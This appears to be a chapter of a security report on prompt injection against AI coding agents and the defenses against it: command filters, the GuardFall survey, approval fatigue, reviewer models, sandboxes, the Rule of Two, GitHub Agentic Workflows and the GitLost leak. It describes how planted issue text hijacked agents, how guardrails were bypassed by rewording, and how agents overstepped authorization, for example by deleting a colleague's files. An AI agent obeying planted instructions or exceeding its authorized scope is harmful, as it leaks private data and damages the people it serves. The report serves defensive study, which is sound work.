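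An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success may rise with each try. Attackers can do much of this in private. Khan tested his injection on a copy of Cline's repository, and anyone with the same workflow file and access to the same model could do the same. The maintainers might then see only one attempt, which had already worked on the copy.

Limiting the number of attempts helps against an attacker who has to practise on the real target. Under the simple formula, cutting attempts from 200 to ten lowers the risk from 63% to about 5%. Detection can help as much. If each failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the attacker shut out for good, the chance of succeeding first is *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*). At *p* = 0.5%, this is about 5% when defenders catch one failure in ten and about 1% when they catch half.

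Both estimates assume that the defender can recognise the same attacker again. Radware's attacker used 74 accounts for 83 posts, so a limit on each account would have had almost no effect. The defender also has to act on a detection before the next attempt, and even Datadog's quick alert came only after the workflow had tried to run the attacker's command. Neither measure stops attackers from rehearsing on their own copy.

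### Whether a low rate is low enough

The attacks that strangers have actually attempted on GitHub mostly fail against current models, and tests that let the attacker adapt show large improvements from one model to the next. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who calls Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Cherny works for the company that sells the model, but the measurements broadly support his claim. An attacker who copies text from a blog post into a few issues will probably fail against a recent model, which is an improvement over the editors of 2025.

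The pessimistic case rests on the same numbers, but also on who can make the attempts and what a success is worth. A failure rate of 5% is tolerable in an agent that can only apply labels. If the agent can reach a publishing token and any stranger can submit text, even one success in several thousand attempts may be too many, and no measured rate is close to low enough to rule that out.

A model that follows planted instructions less often should lead to fewer incidents across many projects, but that doesn't seem like a good reason to give an agent that reads strangers' text access to a valuable secret.

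The choice of model also matters because maintainers may deploy agents that run on older or smaller models than the most publicized ones. Triage is repetitive work that suits a cheap, fast model, and a model of that kind obeyed a fifth of the real attacks in the replay. Small models needn't be this weak. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attacks on coding, though it remained behind Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in operating a graphical desktop, which a triage agent doesn't need to do.

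## Checking a command before it runs

Models resist planted text more often than they used to. A harness can also check each command a model writes before running it and block the harmful ones, but the checks in use vary greatly in strength.

### From forbidden words to fixed choices

The weakest common check is a denylist, a list of words or patterns that a developer associates with damage, such as the name of a program that deletes files. The harness blocks any command that matches an entry on the list. An attacker can get past this check with any harmful command that the developer didn't anticipate.

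An allowlist is safer than a denylist, because a forgotten entry blocks a harmless command instead of letting a harmful one run. But an entry that permits a tool with any options may permit far more than the developer intended. Many ordinary developer tools can delete files, send data or start other programs when given certain options.

Both kinds of list also often fail because the shell interprets a line before running it, which can change which program starts and what it receives. A filter that compares the original text with a list may therefore check a different command from the one that runs. A better check parses the command as the shell would, then applies the filter's rules to the result. Even that may not be enough, because the program that receives the command has its own rules, as Meged's first attack on Claude Code showed.

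The strongest option is to give the model no way to write commands. The developer defines a few actions, each with arguments of a fixed type. The model picks an action, and the harness checks the arguments and performs the action with its own code. Parameterised database queries separate code from data in the same way, and OWASP recommends them for any database operation that uses a model's output.

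### A triage agent with six labels

Suppose a project wants an agent to label each new issue with one of six categories, such as "bug", "question" or "documentation". In one design, the model has a shell and applies the label by writing a command for GitHub's command-line program. The harness then has to decide whether an arbitrary line of text will apply a label and do nothing else.

In the other design, the model returns a single word. If the word is one of the six labels, the harness applies that label itself; otherwise it discards the answer. The harness takes the issue's number from the event that started the workflow, so the model can't relabel a different issue.

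Even a stranger who completely controls the model in this design would struggle to steal a secret through the labels, because each choice among the six labels carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information. If the prompt contained a random 128-bit key, the model would need to label at least 50 issues to reveal all of it.

The harness loses this protection if it also accepts a comment in the model's own words, because a secret can go into the comment, as the credentials in Daelman's test went into the text of an issue. Adding a label on GitHub can also start another workflow, so the six labels should not include one that triggers a release. GitHub's Agentic Workflows apply the same idea more broadly by restricting what an agent may output.

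This design suits triage because all the useful answers fit on a short list. An agent that builds and tests unfamiliar software needs many more commands than anyone can list in advance, so most coding agents have a shell and depend on one of the weaker checks.

### The GuardFall survey

The widest test of these checks is *GuardFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 30 June 2026. The company first found a way past the list of 30 forbidden patterns in Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. It then added ten of the most popular open-source agents as of May 2026, ranked by GitHub stars and community activity. All of them could run shell commands by default.

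The researchers found each agent's filter in its source code and ran it on disguised harmful commands and some openly destructive ones. If a disguised command got through, they tested the agent itself with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a Mac. They planted instructions in material such as project documentation and checked whether the agent altered a marker file.

Ten of the eleven agents failed in some configuration, but only five of those ten had a filter that misjudged commands.

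| How the agent checks commands | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the raw text with patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | opencode passed 16 of 16 disguised commands and Goose 22 of 23; Hermes failed in every category |
| Splits up the command, then compares the text | Cline (optional feature), Roo Code | Cline passed 2 of 13, or 8 of 13 with only a denylist; Roo Code passed 4 of 18 |
| Leaves the decision to a person | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No check once automatic approval is on |
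| Runs commands in a sandbox | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Computer protected by default, exposed once the user turns the sandbox off |
| Interprets the command much as the shell would | Continue | None of 21 ran without permission |

SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* quotes the lead researcher, Omer Ben Simon, as saying that ten agents "leave the gap open" and only one closes it. That is harsh on the two sandboxed agents, which ran destructive commands harmlessly until the researchers switched to a documented mode without the sandbox. The result for the first three agents is more damaging because their filters were on and working as designed. Adding patterns would not have fixed them, since Adversa AI reports that a filter with thirty patterns failed at the same rate as one with three. The scores don't rank the agents precisely because the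 researchers tailored the set of test commands to each filter.

Continue, an open-source coding assistant, splits a command the same way the shell does before it applies any rule, and it checks commands nested inside other commands. If it can't tell what the shell will run, it asks the user. It always refuses a short list of plainly destructive commands, even if the user's settings allow them. Adversa AI acknowledges that this design still has gaps but estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce it in two days.

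The attacks also needed a model that would write the harmful commands and a way to run them without a person's approval. Claude refused direct requests to run a destructive command but often wrote the same command when it looked like routine project work. Automatic approval is common in build pipelines. In Aider, a settings file in a malicious repository could also make commands run automatically. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now ignores a project's settings file if it would turn on automatic approval or switch off permission checks.

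Neither Adversa AI nor SecurityWeek reports a reply from any of the maintainers, so it is unclear whether they accept the findings or have changed their filters. Some may not have intended their filters as security barriers. SWE-agent's maintainers, for instance, say in its documentation that they block certain programs to stop the agent from hanging. The survey did not cover closed products such as Cursor and Claude Code, though Adversa AI expects similar failures there.

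Continue's results also depended on a person deciding whether to run most of the commands it flagged. In its default mode, it blocked or asked about all 24 commands in the live test. In the automatic mode of its command-line version, which skips the questions, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and only the six that it always refuses stayed blocked. Careful parsing also causes more interruptions, because many harmless commands contain parts that the parser can't resolve. Adversa AI expects several unnecessary prompts in a typical session and concedes that these lead people to turn on automatic approval.

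### What the command doesn't show

A perfect parser can establish which program a command will start, but often not what that program will do. A command to run a project's tests is routine, yet it runs whatever code the tests contain. In one of Adversa AI's laboratory attacks, a pull request changed what a project's ordinary test command did, so the attacker did not have to disguise the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a user who approves a setup script also approves any code inside it.

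A harness can read a script before running it, but the script may download more code at run time, as in Hall and Engelbrecht's setup attack. The harness would have to block the download or limit what the downloaded code can reach.

An action can also be valid but wrong. The triage agent might label a report of a serious security flaw "question", and the maintainers might then overlook it. An agent that can delete things can make larger mistakes. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The agent includes a colleague's files, though the user meant only their own. No parser could have detected this mistake, because the command is correct and does what it appears to do.

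### Approval prompts and fatigue

An approval prompt is also a form of validation, in which a person checks the command instead of a filter. The person has an advantage over any parser because they know what they meant by the request. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in actual products show only the raw command on a single line. The user has to work out its effects, often in the middle of another task.

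Users rarely reject a command when asked to approve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve most of them too.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers whose own work is at risk might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these prompts by default. But the artificial setting doesn't easily explain why the rejection rate for dangerous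 commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, in which 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For connecting to the internet or outside tools, 36% said they often did this, and for reading secrets, 21% did. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to often approve some actions without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others).

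Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make people more careful either. Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

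*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A harness that treats past approvals as a preference could therefore turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule.

Many users create such rules themselves. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed any code in a particular programming language, which is nearly as broad because that code can start any other program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with the name of the Python interpreter.

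*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

### Models that approve commands

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model check commands in place of most prompts to the user, the arrangement that Friendly Fire attacked. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* reports that a later version made it the default on every plan.

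In Anthropic's design, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted in them can't reach it directly. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so they can't lead it to approve a bad command. File reads and edits inside the project skip this check. The harness also ignores rules that allow all code in a given programming language to run, because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the second model.

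OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and only three of the seven rejections led the agent to stop and ask the user.

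A reviewer that approves 99% of actions looks no better than an inattentive person, so the useful measure is how many dangerous actions the reviewer stops. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 89% of the commands in the experiment with the testers. It caught 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had rejected. Another 110 got past both. OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of those involving certain kinds of prompt injection.

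Real cases seem to be harder. An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped while working for Anthropic's staff. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models with the reviewer on. This is weak evidence for the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it. The comparison is more informative for Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

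The independent results from Yang and colleagues look much worse. They gave three agents ordinary maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 such actions in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%). Stronger models did no better in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the stronger model refused to give a verdict whenever the harness prompted it to reason about an action. The harness treats a refusal as a block, so it stopped nearly all the bad actions but also many good ones.

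These figures don't conflict much with the companies'. Anthropic's testers faced obviously dangerous commands, whereas most of the actions in this study were wrong only because of an unstated limit. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files or jobs the agent could change, and where, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of those actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with that sentence in the request, none of them proposed an action outside the limits. Users can therefore prevent many of these mistakes by adding a sentence to the request, if they know which limits to state.

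That sentence is less useful against an attacker who can change what a permitted program does. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and that testers misled it into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own experiment suggests that they will review a request badly if it arrives after fifty routine ones, so automatic approval could improve human review by leaving people fewer decisions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations of tired users, in which fewer prompts helped only if the important ones remained.

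## Sandboxes and divided permissions

Parsers, tired developers and reviewing models all let some harmful commands through, so a designer can limit what a command can reach once it runs. On one machine, a sandbox does this. In a build pipeline, the designer can give the job that reads strangers' text different permissions from the job that changes or publishes anything.

### What Claude Code and Codex isolate

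File limits stop a command from altering other projects or the scripts that run when a developer's shell starts, and they can keep it from reading keys. Process isolation stops the command from inspecting other running programs, where Guan's attack on Copilot found the credentials that GitHub had removed from the shell. Network limits stop it from sending data out or downloading more code. The operating system applies these limits while the command runs, so an attacker can't bypass them by disguising the command or hiding the harmful part in a test script.

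A sandbox without network limits can make its file limits less effective, and the reverse is also true. Anthropic points out that a hijacked agent could send out a developer's keys if there were no network limits, and could tamper with the system to regain network access if there were no file limits.

The table compares Claude Code's built-in sandbox, as Anthropic documented it in October 2026, with Codex on a developer's own computer. The Codex details come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

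| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Files holding credentials | Readable unless the user blocks them | User can make chosen files unreadable |
| Network | No sites allowed at first; a new site normally needs approval | Off |
| Agent's own file tools | Outside the sandbox | Inside the same limits |
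| Windows without a Linux layer | Not supported | Supported |

Codex is safer than Claude Code for someone who never opens the settings. A Claude Code user has to turn the sandbox on, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. Even with the sandbox on, the user has to list the credentials to protect, because Anthropic supplies no default list.

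Both products also protect some files inside the folder where the agent can write. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its own settings and to VS Code's project settings. This would have stopped a shell command from making the kind of change that let Copilot approve its own commands in 2025. Codex protects its settings folder and Git's. OpenAI's June list did not include AGENTS.md, the file that carried Meged's attack from one Codex run to the next.

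These limits would have weakened several of the attacks on developers' machines. In Friendly Fire, the malicious program could still have run, but without network access or readable keys it would have had little to steal and nowhere to send it. Hall and Engelbrecht's setup attack had to fetch a command from an unfamiliar server, and either sandbox would have blocked that request or held it for approval.

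### What a sandbox leaves open

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and add-ons that connect it to other services run with the developer's full access. In Microsoft's test, the file reader that exposed an API key ran outside the sandbox. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore recommends running all of Claude Code inside a boundary such as a container or a virtual machine.

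Commands can also run outside the sandbox by design. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. A user who has already allowed every command from a tool may never see a prompt. Anthropic offers a setting that turns these retries off.

Network limits don't stop stolen data from leaving through a site that the user has allowed. Guan's attacks showed this with GitHub, and Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can open a route for stolen data. Anthropic's sandbox also allows or blocks a connection based on the site name that the program supplies and, by default, does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a hostile program might reach sites that the user has not allowed. OpenAI lets its own staff's copies of Codex reach expected sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, which is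 sensible but doesn't help when the data leaves through an expected site.

A secret inside a sandbox is available to any code that runs there. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* makes this point about code that agents write. OpenAI also warns that a malicious project in a development container could steal even Codex's credentials if the user has switched off the inner sandbox. Codex's cloud version therefore has a separate setup phase, which has access to the secrets and can download packages. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access. This protects the secrets from a misled agent, though presumably not from a malicious package that runs during setup.

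Claude Code can instead give a command a placeholder for a token. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real token when the command contacts a permitted site. A thief who copies the placeholder gets nothing useful. But a hijacked command can still use the real token through the proxy, for example to change code on GitHub if the token permits it.

Files can also outlast the sandbox that produced them. Cline's cache and the folder shared by OpenAI's two Codex runs both carried files from a less trusted job to a more trusted one. Sandboxing the earlier job would not make its files safe for the later one, so the later job has to start from a clean copy or check what it loads.

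### The Rule of Two

The rule that Microsoft recommends to maintainers comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which gives designers a way to decide which powers an agent should have at all. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
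- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta built partly on programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which combines private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Meta's version is broader because property C also includes changing things. An agent that could delete a database but not send anything out would still have property C.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires a person's approval or some other reliable check. An agent may also change which properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could read the web without access to private data, then lose outside communication before it opens an internal system. Any planted text would still be in its prompt, so outside communication has to stay off for the rest of the session.

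Coding agents lose useful abilities when they follow the rule. A typical agent on a developer's machine reads other people's documentation, can use the developer's keys, and runs commands that reach the network. Without the network, it can't install packages or deliver its work, and without the keys, it can't test against real services. Meta's coding example keeps both and instead excludes untrusted input by filtering everything the agent reads by author. A company may manage that with its internal code, but an open-source project would struggle because strangers write its bug reports and most of its dependencies.

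Asking the user for approval does not reliably stop an attack. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that approval may be disruptive or ineffective when an agent works in the background.

Another objection to the rule is that two of the three properties are also enough to do harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram from Meta's article that labels every pair "Safe". That label is too strong. The documentation bot that Microsoft studied had properties A and C and needed no secret to prepare a harmful change. An agent with properties A and B can give a developer a false verdict on a malicious change, and one with B and C can delete a colleague's files without an attacker's involvement.

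Meta's text is more careful than the diagram. It claims only to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and it excludes an agent's own mistakes and false statements in its answers. One could also defend the rule by counting any repository that other people install from as a sensitive system, but then most useful coding agents would have property B. The rule is more useful for rejecting designs than for approving them. A workflow with all three properties and no reliable check needs changing, but someone still has to work out what a workflow with only two could do.

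### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub released Agentic Workflows, whose design Microsoft recommends, as a public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) dates the full release to 28 October. A maintainer describes a task in plain English, and GitHub's software compiles the description into a workflow with set permissions.

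GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that treats the agent as hostile. The company expects the agent to try to read and change things it shouldn't, and to misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

In the triage example, the agent would run in its own container and could read the issue but not change it. The container does not hold the model's API key, which a separate proxy adds to the agent's requests. Another container holds the credentials for GitHub's tools. A firewall limits which sites the agent can contact. Because the whole agent runs in the container, its file reader is under the same restrictions as its shell.

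To label the issue, the agent records a request and then exits. Ordinary software checks whether the maintainer allowed that kind of change and whether the agent has stayed within its quota, such as three pull requests per run. It also removes secrets and unwanted links from the text. A separate job with write permission applies the label only after these steps. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) defines the boundary between the agent that proposes a change and the software that makes it.

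GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another job that checks the agent's output for signs of injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before the changes are applied. GitHub calls this analysis AI-powered, so an attacker might mislead it as well as the agent. The fixed checks are more dependable because no wording in an issue can raise a quota or permit a forbidden operation.

GitHub compromised on file access by letting the agent read, but not change, the runner's files, with selected folders hidden. Coding agents need compilers and other tools that are already on the runner, and installing a second copy in the container would have meant maintaining more software and allowing more sites through the firewall. A secret in a folder that nobody thought to hide would presumably still be readable.

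Maintainers can also bypass the design's protections through their own configuration. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover write permissions given directly to the agent, or custom jobs that a maintainer adds. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a feature that holds an agent's less confident changes to issues until a person approves them. GitHub calls this "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can make a change directly instead of suggesting it.

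### GitLost

Noma Security found a way to leak private files through this design without breaking out of the container or stealing a key. Levi, who leads research at the company, published the attack as "GitLost" on 6 July 2026.

Noma's test workflow ran when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automation assigned it, the agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from one public and one private repository and posted the contents of both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings.

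SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) repeats Noma's description of the flaw as critical. An attacker needs no account in the organisation, and a private repository can hold far more sensitive material than a README. However, Noma ran the attack on repositories it had set up itself, and it does not say how many organisations grant such broad access. Willison described a very similar attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), crediting it to Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. In that attack, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to reveal private information through GitHub's official connector for AI tools.

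Levi told The Register that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but did not reply to The Register. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported in July that GitHub had not added it.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames the leak on a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could get past with the right wording. Much of that is fair, because whoever set up the workflow gave an agent that reads strangers' issues access to private code and a public place to write. That breaks the Rule of Two. An agent that could read only the public repository would have had nothing private to reveal.

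But GitHub's design also had a flaw that better settings would only have hidden. It checked whether the agent was allowed to comment and whether the comment contained anything that looked like a secret. The comment passed because ordinary prose from a private README doesn't look like a password. Unless the model refused, nothing stopped text from a private repository from going into a public one, and the rest of the design is meant to avoid depending on the model to refuse. Read-only access is also less safe than it sounds, since it was all the access the attack needed.

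Software could block this leak by tracking where text came from. The Next Web wrote that the flaw has no code fix, which is right about prompt injection in general but too pessimistic about this leak.

### Labels that follow the data

GitHub has built part of such a system. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the system is based on decentralised information flow control, an older security model that the FIDES project has also applied to agents. Every piece of data has two sets of tags. The secrecy set *S* records which private sources the data came from, and the integrity set *I* records how much the project trusts it. The agent also has both sets, but its *I* is the minimum trust it requires.

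The agent may read something only if

*S*(data) ⊆ *S*(agent) and *I*(data) ⊇ *I*(agent).

It may write to a place only if

*S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(place) and *I*(place) ⊆ *I*(agent).

Under these rules, GitLost fails at its last step, posting the public comment. The agent can read the private README only if its secrecy set includes a tag for that repository. A public comment has an empty secrecy set, which lacks that tag, so the software refuses the comment. The software compares only the tags, so rewording the issue would make no difference. But an agent with access to private code could not answer the public in that session, even when its answer would have revealed nothing private.

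GitHub does not yet enforce secrecy. GitHub Next says the system tracks data from private repositories but cannot prevent leaks between repositories. For now, maintainers have to limit which repositories the agent can read, and one setting restricts it to public ones.

The integrity half does work, and it controls whose text the agent sees. A maintainer can restrict a code-writing agent to merged material. For triage, GitHub Next suggests a looser restriction that still excludes accounts with no history. That can exclude a new user's first bug report, which is the sort of issue a triage agent should handle. It also might not stop a determined attacker, since many of the accounts in Radware's campaign had genuine histories.

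The labels also depend mostly on who posted the content, even when someone else decided what it said. Content from a collaborator counts as approved. In Lisichkin's attack on Google's repository, a stranger could influence what an agent posted from a collaborator's account, and a filter like this one would have let the agent's comment through. Stricter tracking would give the comment no more trust than the least trusted text the agent had read.

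GitHub Next gives no figures for how many attacks the filter stops or how much useful material it hides, so the argument for using it on coding tasks depends on the reasoning behind its rules.

### Testing the controls on the Cline chain

Limits on credentials matter most when other defenses have failed. Microsoft advises maintainers to give each token only the permissions its workflow needs, to use a separate key for each workflow and environment, and to watch for use from unfamiliar addresses. Trivy had instead shared one token among many workflows. Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. They would have helped at Nx, where the intruder waited two days between attacking the workflow and publishing the packages. They do little against code that uses a credential as soon as it finds one.

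The table applies these and other controls to the Cline attack. It assumes that the intruder got the npm token by the route Khan and Bargury reconstructed, from the issue title through the triage agent and the shared cache to the nightly release job.

| Control | Link it would have broken | What the attacker could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent with no shell and no tools for writing files | The issue title could not have made the agent install the attacker's package | Mislead the agent's replies, or look for another way into the pipeline |
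| No shared cache for release jobs | The nightly job would not have loaded files saved by the triage job | Run code in the triage job and steal the model's API key |
| Separate publishing identities for nightly and stable builds | The nightly token could not have published version 2.3.0 of the stable package | Publish a malicious nightly build |
| Short-lived credentials, with permanent tokens disabled | A stolen credential would have expired before 17 February | Publish from inside the nightly job while its credential was valid |
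| Verified revocation | The exposed token would have stopped working by 11 February, when Cline said it had | Publish at any time before that |

Any one of these would probably have prevented the release that users installed on 17 February, but they are not equally good. Restricting the agent's tools sacrifices the least functionality, since a triage agent has little need for a shell, and it stops the attack before any of the attacker's code runs. The cache control protects the publishing tokens from every other job in the repository, including jobs that don't use a model. Separate identities would have protected users of the stable version but not users of the nightly one.

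Verified revocation comes last in the chain, but it depends least on the reconstruction being right. Checking that npm rejected the old token would have worked even if the token had leaked in some way that nobody has discovered, in which case removing the agent's shell might not have helped.

The Rule of Two would have been easy to misapply here. If Cline had moved the model's API key into a proxy, as GitHub's design does, the triage job alone would have seemed to have only two of the three properties, even though the cache still connected it to the publishing tokens. To apply the rule properly, a maintainer has to count everything that other jobs will later load from the agent's job, as well as what the agent can reach while it runs.
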